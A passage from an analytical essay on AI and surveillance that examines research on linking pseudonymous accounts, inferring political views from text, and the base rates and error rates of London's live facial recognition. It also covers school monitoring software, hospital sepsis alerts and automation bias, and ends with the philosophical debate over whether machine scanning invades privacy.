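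Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases. Even if it does, precision will fall if recall is lower. Among 1,000 accounts, a recall of 45.1% at 99% precision means 451 correct matches and about five wrong ones. If users were more careful and there were only 45 correct matches, with the same five errors, precision would be about 90%.

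In the main tests, everyone the system looked for was also somewhere in the pool. In a real search, many would not be. The paper gives a formula for this case:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match in the pool. *R* is the share of those people the system matches correctly, and *W* is the share it matches to someone else. *F* is the share of people without a true match whom the system matches to someone anyway. If *R* is 45% and both *W* and *F* are 0.5%, precision is 99% when everyone has a match, 90% when one person in ten does and 47% when one in a hundred does.

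Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. That would require *F* to be about one in a million. They tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, so the result must rest on a threshold at which none of these was falsely matched. But that is also compatible with a true *F* of 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%. The test was therefore far too small to establish the claim, though it may be right.

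A larger pool also makes matching harder, because more strangers will resemble the person sought. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% among 1,000 Hacker News users to 55.2% among 89,000. Without the reasoning stage, it fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. The researchers fitted a line to the results with reasoning:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(pool size)

Each tenfold increase in candidates lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. Extending the line to a million candidates gives 45%, though this is well beyond the range of the data. As with unicity, the decline is slow enough that being one of many candidates offers limited protection.

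Weaker methods may lose more accuracy as the pool grows. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tries to match chatbot conversations to their authors by comparing embeddings. This method correctly identified 50–75% of users in a pool of about 30, but at most 10% in pools of 500 to 1,500. The pools came from different collections of conversations, so size may not be the only cause.

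Language models add much less when the data are already in tidy columns. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix experiment with pools of 1,000 users. Given eight slightly inaccurate ratings by one person, the classical method found the right record more than 98% of the time, and language-model agents did about the same. With only two ratings, the classical method succeeded 56–60% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 79%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53%.

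Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. Classical matching methods could not have handled these without a great deal of manual work. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The researchers had picked the 40 histories from about 1.6 million because they contained repeated clues, so the one-in-four rate cannot be generalized to all search histories.

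### Inferring traits from text

A model can infer a trait from a single text, whereas linkage needs a second record to match. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either a Republican or a Democratic community. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, read their texts, guessed each user's party and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

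The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On this task, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect answers would score 1. From a single text, the model scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. Combining its most confident predictions about each user raised the scores to 0.69 and 0.80, even without texts from the politics category. Debates about religion revealed more than those about sport or music. The model also tended to be more confident about texts with politically charged words such as "Tesla".

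People can do this too. When the researchers asked five annotators to check the Reddit labels by reading users' comments, the annotators were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. The annotators and the model did not work under equal conditions, but the annotators' success gives no reason to think the model detected anything people would miss.

The choice of users also made the test easier for the model. They were split evenly between the two parties, all American, and more willing than most people to show their politics. A search for a view held by only one person in a hundred would have the same low precision as the search for heart failure in watch data.

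*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that AI models were better than people at guessing some of users' traits from the advertisements those users saw online. The best model guessed education correctly 51% of the time and employment 53% of the time, compared with 34% and 38% for people. Both the model and the people did poorly on income. Given all of a user's advertisements, a model guessed party preference correctly 42% of the time, well above the study's baselines.

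A weak inference does less harm if it comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. Stated confidence was informative in the political test, where the least confident guesses were no better than chance and the most confident scored above 0.8. But Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) invented 150 people, gave 12 models three facts about each, and set tasks such as choosing the person a birthday gift or describing their flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person had no support in the three facts. The share was 27% for the most concrete task and 59% for the most imaginative.

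An unsupported claim here may still be true, and asking a model to describe a flat it has no information about invites invention. A request to profile a stranger from a few records could do the same. Having the models check their own claims helped only partly. A model could usually rank its claims from better to worse supported, with an area under the curve of 0.58 to 0.83. But the models that flagged the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, although with only 12 models this could be chance.

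Models also rely more on stereotypes when they have little information about a person. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models the usernames of people on X and had them guess those people's traits from whatever they could find online. On test accounts with little activity, the models relied on names and profile pictures, which biased their guesses about gender and politics. The bias largely disappeared among 1,384 real users, most of whom had posted more. People who post little may therefore be more likely to end up with a false profile.

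### Correlations too subtle for people

Sparrow and Hatherley say AI can find correlations too subtle for a person to observe. The evidence from text mostly supports a weaker claim. Lermen and colleagues write that their models rely on the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, but at a lower cost. An investigator could find the hospital worker who takes the ferry, but could not read 89,000 accounts to do so.

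*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) describes research on premature babies in intensive care. Hospitals used to discard almost all the readings from the babies' monitors. When researchers analysed the full stream, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared, and hospitals now look for these signs in real time. Müller adds that machine learning can find patterns that nobody was looking for and nobody can explain.

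An unrestricted search also finds patterns that arise only by chance. Suppose an analyst has a list of known fraudsters and tests 10,000 features, from shoe size to the hour of their last phone call, for a connection with fraud. If none of these features is related to fraud, about ten will still pass the test at a significance level of 0.1%. If ten additional features really are related and the test detects eight of them, the analyst has about 18 patterns, more than half of them false. The results do not show which patterns are real, and a false one can seem plausible, since it is easy to think of a reason why fraudsters might phone late at night.

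One remedy is a stricter threshold, set by dividing 5% by the number of tests. The resulting level of 0.0005% keeps the chance of even one false pattern below 5% but misses more of the real ones. Another remedy is to test the surviving patterns on people whose data was not used in the search. If the analyst retests ten false patterns at the 0.1% level, the chance that any of them passes again is only about 1%. Lermen and colleagues took a similar precaution by tuning their system on one set of Reddit histories and reporting its results on another. Retesting no longer protects against false patterns if the analyst keeps adjusting the search until the second group produces the desired result.

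A pattern can pass such tests and still not be useful. In a million records, a correlation of 0.005 easily passes even the stricter threshold, yet it accounts for only 0.0025% of the variation. Before acting on a pattern, an agency needs to know its precision at the real base rate. It also needs results from another place and a later time. The link between depression and location data, for example, looked strong among students but nearly vanished in a national sample. The agency should also check that the pattern reflects the people themselves rather than how they were recorded, since some photo-location systems had partly learned to recognise photographers.

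Checking a pattern requires many confirmed cases. A bank may have thousands of proven frauds a year to test a pattern on. Terrorist attacks are much rarer, and the attackers may have little in common, so a pattern that fits all the known cases could easily be a coincidence.

Automation can also remove the check of human interpretation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, says in its *Data Mining Whitepaper* (2025) that data mining once found patterns for a person to interpret, whereas predictive systems now find and interpret them. Without an explanation for a pattern, people can't tell under what conditions it will stop holding.

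### Pattern-of-life analysis

Pattern-of-life analysis reconstructs a person's routine from their records. Software uses location records to identify places the person visits regularly, such as home and work. It also identifies which other phones are often nearby and whom the person calls. An analyst can use the resulting description of a normal week to predict where the person will be on Thursday evening or to notice a change in routine.

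The method combines retrieval, linkage and inference, and each can introduce errors. Phones that are often in the same place, or cars that pass the same cameras every morning, may belong to strangers. A break in routine shows only that something changed. A man who stops going to work is far more likely to be ill or on holiday than preparing a crime.

According to Just Security, intelligence agencies did this kind of analysis well before language models, using platforms such as Palantir's Gotham that combined many data sources. Language models could extend the analysis to messages, reports and other free text. They would also let an analyst start from a characteristic instead of a person, for example by asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest. Just Security bases this on published experiments, including studies that matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles, rather than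 on an observed case of an agency doing it.

### Evidence about intelligence agencies

There is good evidence that US agencies hold the necessary data. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023, EPIC) describes a declassified report that found the agencies were buying growing amounts of commercial data, including location data, without knowing how much they had or what they were doing with it. In 2020, the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

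There is also evidence that the agencies use AI, though mostly for other or unspecified tasks. The CIA has produced an intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (2026). None of these statements reveals whose records the models process.

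*AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025) reports that a US privacy oversight board found that AI tools, including Clearview AI's facial recognition, had become central to the FBI's counterterrorism work. The board also disclosed that the FBI uses commercial data, but found that it does not use the real-time location data available from wireless carriers.

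ODNI states that it does no data mining as the 2007 act defines it, but its National Counterterrorism Center does something close. When the center receives a general warning of an attack, analysts use what they know of the groups behind similar threats, such as how they travel and communicate, to narrow down the data. They then compare what remains with terrorism records. Analysts choose the pattern, so this is not open-ended discovery, but the search can lead to people nobody suspected before. ODNI's statement covers only its own offices in 2024. Agencies such as the CIA report separately, and a classified annex describes the work of another ODNI center.

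Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, says that the US government wants to use AI to analyse data it has bought or collected incidentally. Scott cites a press report about failed contract talks between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The report is evidence of what officials wanted, but it does not show that any agency has analysed data this way or already uses AI to profile whole populations.

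In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that intelligence agencies can "likely" use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, and track and predict movement. The group says this is surmise based on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. The best-documented uses on its list are modest. In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. The group's inference is reasonable, since the techniques exist and the agencies have money and data, but it cannot show how many people such analysis covers or how often the results are wrong.

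## Automatic alerts and human review

An analyst who searches a database decides when to look and what to look for. An automatic alert system examines every new record as it arrives and shows a person only the few it flags. How well this works depends on how often the alerts are right and how people respond to them.

### From incoming data to action

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, describes how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use it. A camera films the street, and software turns each face into an embedding. The software then scores how similar this embedding is to that of each person on the watchlist. If a score is above a threshold the police have set, a nearby officer gets an alert, reviews the match and decides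 whether to approach the person. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the technology, but these steps are not in dispute.

A system that runs "without human oversight" may have no person involved in one or more of four steps: collecting the data, scoring it, selecting cases and acting on them. In London, officers choose the street, hours, watchlist and threshold beforehand. Software then collects and scores the data and selects cases, and officers act on them. An entrance gate that stays shut when a face doesn't match also automates the last step, so nobody decides to keep that particular visitor out.

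Human reviewers check only what the software selects. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system issues an alert for about one face in 1,600, and nobody reviews the rest. Officers can therefore catch a false alert, but not a wanted person whom the software missed. Whether scanning the other faces counts as surveillance is disputed.

### Matching a list and detecting anomalies

When a system matches a passer-by's face to a police photograph on a list, the match is either right or wrong, and a passport will usually show which. The list may be out of date, but that is a separate error.

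An anomaly detection model learns what is usual from past data instead of checking against a list. It flags anything that differs from the usual by more than a set amount, such as a nurse who withdraws three times as much morphine as other nurses. The model's score measures how unusual something is, not how dangerous it is. The nurse may be stealing drugs, or may work with cancer patients who need more morphine.

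An investigation can establish whether a nurse stole morphine, but two competent reviewers who know all the facts may still disagree about whether someone's behaviour was "suspicious" or their writing "concerning". For a system meant to flag such things, precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on whose judgement counts as correct. A high figure reported by a company may mean only that its reviewers agree with its software.

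### When false alarms outnumber correct alerts

Suppose a million people walk past a camera, the police are looking for 100 of them, and the system detects 90 of those 100. The number of false alerts depends on how often the system wrongly flags the other 999,900 people.

| False-alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |
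| 0.001% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |

When few passers-by are being sought, most alerts are correct only if the false-alert rate is lower than the share of passers-by being sought multiplied by the share of them the system detects. If 0.01% are being sought and the system detects 90% of them, that limit is 0.009%. Even a system that is right about 99.9% of innocent passers-by has a false-alert rate of 0.1%, about eleven times the limit, so most of its alerts are wrong.

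A common objection to scanning crowds is that false alarms will far outnumber correct alerts. In this example, they do at a false-alert rate of 0.1% but not at 0.001%. But the result also depends on the base rate. If the police were looking for only one person in the million, precision would again be 8%, even at the lower false-alert rate. Greater accuracy also doesn't help where people can't agree on what counts as a correct alert.

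The length of the watchlist matters too. If each comparison with the wrong person has a small probability *f* of passing the threshold, the chance that a stranger matches somebody on a list of *N* people is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *f*

so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. Tests of a system from the company Corsight, which Essex Police had used, fit this closely. It wrongly matched one stranger in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 images and one in 5,700 with 18,000, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Adding names to a list is therefore worthwhile only if those people are reasonably likely to walk past the camera.

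### Live facial recognition in London

The Met publishes a log of every deployment, which makes its system unusually easy to check. The 2026 figures below are totals of the entries from 6 January to 16 October in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The figures for the earlier year come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025).

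| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 |

By the Met's count, about 99.4% of alerts in 2026 were correct. The log lists roughly 50 further alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of these were false, almost 98% of alerts would still have been correct. The false-alert rate was about 0.0004%, lower than the best rate in the example above. The base rate was at least six times the one in that example, since about 600 of every million faces correctly matched someone on the list. The objection about false alarms therefore does not hold for the Met's present system.

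The share of false alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, although the 2020 figure rests on only eight alerts. A higher match threshold probably explains part of the improvement. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.60. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the software wrongly matched one in 6,000 people who weren't on the list, Computer Weekly reports. The Met now uses a threshold of 0.64 and watchlists of around 18,000 images. At the rate measured in the test, watchlists of that size would have produced about 1,400 false alerts in 2026 instead of 17, and about a third of all alerts would have been wrong. Newer software and sharper images may also have helped.

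The higher threshold must also have lowered recall, but we can't tell from the log by how much, because nobody counts the wanted people who pass without triggering an alert. Measuring the drop would require a test in which volunteers on the watchlist walk past the camera. In the Corsight tests, detection rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for black men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

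A British Transport Police trial had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations by June 2026 and produced one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At the Met's rates, the same number of faces would have produced about one false alert and 200 correct ones. The two operations therefore had similar false-alert rates but differed in the number of correct matches. A much shorter watchlist would explain the difference, as would a list of people who don't use those stations.

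#### Correct alerts that lead to no arrest

Only about half of the Met's alerts led to an arrest. Garbett reports that in 2025 officers arrested 1,130 people after alerts and stopped another 925 without taking further action. Very few of those 925 stops came from false alerts, so better software would do little to reduce their number. Watchlists include people who must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop them just to check that they are complying. One such check in July 2025 found a man using a private browser in breach of his order, and he went to prison.

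The arrests also don't show how much the cameras help, because the police might have found some of these people anyway. Garbett complains that the Met has never published the full cost of the deployments or the number of officers they require. Without those figures, nobody can compare the cameras with other ways of using the same officers.

#### Errors by ethnic group

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people the system falsely flagged in 2024–25 were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

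Whether the imbalance could be due to chance depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to black people. If half did, at least eight of ten false alerts would fall on black people about 5% of the time, which is borderline by the usual standard for statistical significance. If a quarter did, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. Black people make up less than a seventh of London's population, but the Met often deploys the cameras in areas with fewer white residents than average.

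A real imbalance could come from the watchlist rather than the software. A false match requires someone similar on the watchlist, so a group with many entries will get more false alerts even if the software distinguishes all faces equally well. The threshold can also affect the imbalance. The National Physical Laboratory found that black people had significantly more false matches than white or Asian people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, where false matches were more common overall. The Met's higher threshold should reduce this problem, but the 2026 log does not give the ethnicity of the 17 people falsely flagged.

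#### Fixed cameras

The Met has mostly run the system from vans. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tried cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. Staff monitored these remotely and switched them on only when officers were in the area, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during Live Facial Recognition pilot* (2026). Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during 24 operations, which led to 173 arrests and one false alert. As of June, the Met planned to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

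Fixed cameras could run all day, as Garbett fears, but an alert is of little use if no officer is close enough to respond. So for now, the number of available officers limits how long the system operates more than the cameras do.

### Monitoring pupils' writing

Many US schools use software that scans what students write and upload in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. One vendor, Gaggle, uses software to collect and score the material. Its employees review much of what the software flags, and the school decides what to do.

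The Associated Press obtained records from a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, that used Gaggle. Lurye (2025), in *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms*, reports that the software flagged about 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. By their judgement, precision was a little over a third, even after Gaggle's review. That is far below the Met's figure, but the two are hard to compare because officials cannot check a document to find out whether a poem about death is a cry for help.

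A school may reasonably accept many false alarms to find one suicidal child. Educators credit the software with saving lives, though Lurye found no independent research showing that it lowers suicide rates or violence. Such research is difficult because suicides are rare and nobody can know what a pupil would have done without the intervention.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the school responds. A quiet talk with a counsellor does little harm. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose classmates had teased her about her tan made an offensive joke in an online chat about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her, and she spent a night in jail. Her words resembled a threat, so the software had arguably worked as intended, but anyone who read the whole conversation could have seen that she was joking. People made every decision after the alert, but state law required schools to report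 any threat of mass violence to the police at once, which left little room to consider the context.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, according to Lurye. These counts do not show whether the software found 72 children in danger or officials reacted too strongly.

### Hospital warnings

Hospitals use similar systems to warn staff that a patient's condition is getting worse. Many are designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early antibiotics can be vital. Nurses and machines collect vital signs, laboratory results and other data. Software calculates a risk score from these records and alerts a doctor or nurse when the score passes a threshold. Clinicians then decide on treatment.

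Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the US, sold a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
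|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Recall was 33% and precision 12%. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model was bad at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, and it flagged 17% of those without it. A low base rate does not explain these results, because sepsis occurred in almost 7% of stays, which made it hundreds of times more common than wanted people in the station example. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not been given antibiotics in good time.

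The test shows how poorly one version of one model ranked patients at one hospital, and Epic has since revised the model. The test did not measure whether the alerts helped or harmed patients, though later studies of other systems measured deaths.

In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) compared sepsis patients at five US hospitals according to whether a clinician had confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those with a prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of almost 19%. But the study was not randomized. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner on quieter wards or for patients with more obvious symptoms, and these patients might have done better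 anyway.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues tested a model in Taiwan that used heart tracings to warn doctors about patients at high risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients whose doctors received the warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the other patients.

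*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial, with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched the alerts on at different times, in random order. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts. The system applied a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness, with no machine learning. Doctors generally regard this rule as a crude test for sepsis.

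Together, these results suggest that alerts can save lives, and that ranking patients well is not the only reason and may not be the main one. A crude alert may help if it makes a nurse check a patient an hour earlier. The Michigan test is still a good reason not to trust a supplier's own accuracy figures, but it does not show that hospital alerts fail in general.

### Monitoring health workers

Sparrow and Hatherley predicted in 2019 that hospitals would soon use AI to monitor employees' performance. Systems that alert clinicians about patients already make such monitoring possible. Adams and colleagues compared prompt and late responses to such alerts, which required a record of when clinicians dealt with each one. A manager could use the same record to rank doctors by how quickly they respond.

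Some systems monitor staff directly. Hospitals keep many drugs in electronic cabinets that record who takes what, and software can search these records for signs of theft. Knight, May and colleagues (2022) tested such a model in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*. It detected 96.6% of the high-risk transactions and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the others. It identified 22 known thieves an average of 160 days earlier than the hospitals had. Knight's company develops this kind of software, so an outside test would be valuable here too.

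Stopping a thief five months earlier protects patients, who may otherwise go without pain relief. But if one transaction in 1,000 were a theft, at these rates only 2% of flagged transactions would be thefts, so a single flag would be no basis for an accusation. Repeated flags for the same nurse would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but often they won't be, because a nurse on a cancer ward will look unusual every day for the same innocent reason. The cabinet and the software collect the data, score it and select what to flag, and the nurse's protection depends on the person who investigates.

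Automatic monitoring can also be more accurate than a human observer. Hospitals traditionally send auditors to see whether staff clean their hands. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) fitted sensors to the soap and sanitiser dispensers in a Canadian hospital. Their paper, *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system*, reports that staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight, so the auditors had been recording unusually good behaviour. Sensors that run all the time reduce this bias and may prevent infections. If they also identify each worker, staff lose the time they used to have unmonitored.

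### Video analysis by language models

Older video analysis relies on rules and fixed categories. An installer might draw a line across the image of a car park and set the system to send an alert whenever a person crosses it after 10 p.m. To recognise people, vehicles or guns, the software needs a model trained on many labelled pictures of each. It can't detect anything outside the categories it was trained on, and it can't distinguish a burglar from an employee returning for a coat.

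Vision-language models remove much of this restriction. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, explains that such a model might find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra looks like a striped horse. It can also consider more of the scene, such as what people are carrying or how they seem to be related. Users can write alert rules in ordinary language instead of choosing from a menu. Stanley's examples include "Let me know if any kids walk on my lawn" and a request for an alert when a black man enters the neighbourhood.

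Stanley estimates that analysing an hour of video cost about ten cents in early 2025. At that rate, the city with 1,000 cameras discussed earlier would spend $2,400 a day, whereas having people watch the footage would mean paying 3,000 of them. SC Media reports that the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, also plans to use AI to analyse footage from security cameras.

Checking more footage automatically also produces more false alerts. If a model checks each of the 1,000 cameras once a minute, it makes 1.44 million judgements a day. A false-alert rate of 0.1% would produce 1,440 false alerts a day, or one a minute. The staff could write a narrower rule to reduce them, but the system would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

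Stanley warns that these models are unreliable. IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, tested one product and found some results very impressive and others very bad. Models have improved a good deal since then, so errors such as miscounting people are probably less common. But better recognition does not help with a rule such as "tell me if someone is behaving suspiciously", because the rule leaves the definition of "suspicious" to the model.

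For *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three models videos from home security cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models' answers almost never reported a crime, but they recommended calling the police for between 20% and 45% of the videos, depending on the model. The videos that led to this recommendation also differed between models. A homeowner who changed supplier could therefore be advised to call the police about different events, even if the alert rule stayed the same.

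### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many useless ones. Ancker and colleagues (2017) measured it among primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. When a system has low precision, reviewers can therefore miss correct alerts because they have stopped reading them.

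Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. High precision may encourage it, because if more than 99% of alerts are right, an officer who believes every one will seldom be wrong and will get little practice at recognising errors.

Expertise only partly protects people from following a computer's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the very experienced ones.

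The best evidence from facial recognition comes from the Met's early trials. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of them for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Officers considered 42 alerts and rejected 16 as not credible, so they did not simply accept every alert. They accepted the other 26 and stopped 22 people. Their review removed many false alerts, but only eight of the 22 people they stopped were the people on the watchlist.

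Precision is now far higher, but reviewers still miss many of the few remaining errors. The Metropolitan Police reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. Review before the encounter therefore prevented at most four mistaken stops. Officers corrected the other six errors by talking to the people flagged, and they arrested none of the ten.

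A conversation doesn't always resolve a false alert so quickly. In February 2024, before the period those figures cover, the system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station as he returned from volunteering with a group that protects young people from knife crime. Garbett recounts that officers held Thompson for 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport. He had no legal duty to carry identification, and officers might have held someone without such a photograph for longer.

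Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored photographs. The Met says that a person always reviews these matches. This kind of search makes reviewers' work harder, because the software looks for the most similar faces in a large collection and may rank an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect first. The reviewer then has to distinguish the suspect from someone the software selected for that resemblance.

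At least nine people in the US had been wrongly arrested after such mistakes by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so the officers could have ruled Woodruff out without knowing anything about facial recognition. We can't tell from these nine cases how often reviewers fail, because nobody has counted the searches in which a reviewer correctly rejected a match, and other wrongful arrests may never have become public.

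## Whether scanning by machine is surveillance, and what is wrong with it

When live facial recognition cameras scan a crowd, nobody looks at the faces that trigger no alert. On one view, nothing has happened to those people, because no human has learned anything about them.

Richard Posner (2005), then a US federal judge, defended this view in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a Washington Post article. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring US citizens' communications without following the law that normally governs such surveillance. Posner wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Because there is too much data for people to read, computers first search it for names, addresses and phone numbers that may be of interest. Posner argued that a computer is not sentient, and that this search keeps intelligence officers from reading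 most of the private data.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person loses privacy only when someone comes to know something about them.
2. A scanning machine knows nothing.
3. Therefore scanning affects only the people whose records reach a human being.

Even if this is correct, scanning can still be surveillance. Sparrow and Hatherley's definition requires deliberate scrutiny but not a human reader. Police who set software to examine a crowd are therefore conducting surveillance of the whole crowd. Some defenders of the NSA programme accepted the word "surveillance". Edwin Meese, a former US attorney general, said on television, "This isn't eavesdropping, it is just surveillance."

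The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that losing privacy is the only way scanning can affect anyone. The philosopher Kevin Macnish accepts both premises but rejects this assumption. Four cases help test the argument.

| Case | What the software does | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden camera in someone's home | Stores video | Nothing, because nobody ever watches it |
| A spam filter | Reads every message and sorts it | The owner sees their own mail |
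| A hospital monitor | Checks a patient's vital signs day and night | Staff see alerts, and readings if they look |
| An agent that reads all of a company's messages | Compares each message with a description | Managers see only the matches |

### Privacy as access and privacy as control

The first premise expresses the access account of privacy. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends it with the example of a diary left in a café. The owner comes back half an hour later and finds that a stranger has kept it safe without opening it. The owner had no control over the diary during that time, but Macnish argues that the owner lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, a government that collects emails and never reads them has not reduced anyone's privacy.

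The rival control account, which Macnish acknowledges is more popular, holds that people have privacy as long as they control who gets information about them. It implies that the hidden camera reduces privacy as soon as it records. Julie Inness, a leading defender of the control account, describes a woman who hides under her bed from a peeping Tom. He never sees her, but Inness says he has invaded her privacy by forcing her to hide in her own bedroom. Macnish replies that the man invaded a private space but only threatened to learn something about her.

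Cases in which someone could look but doesn't are a problem for the control account. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The people next door have lost control over who can see them at home, yet Thomson held that the neighbour violates their right to privacy only by pointing the device at their house.

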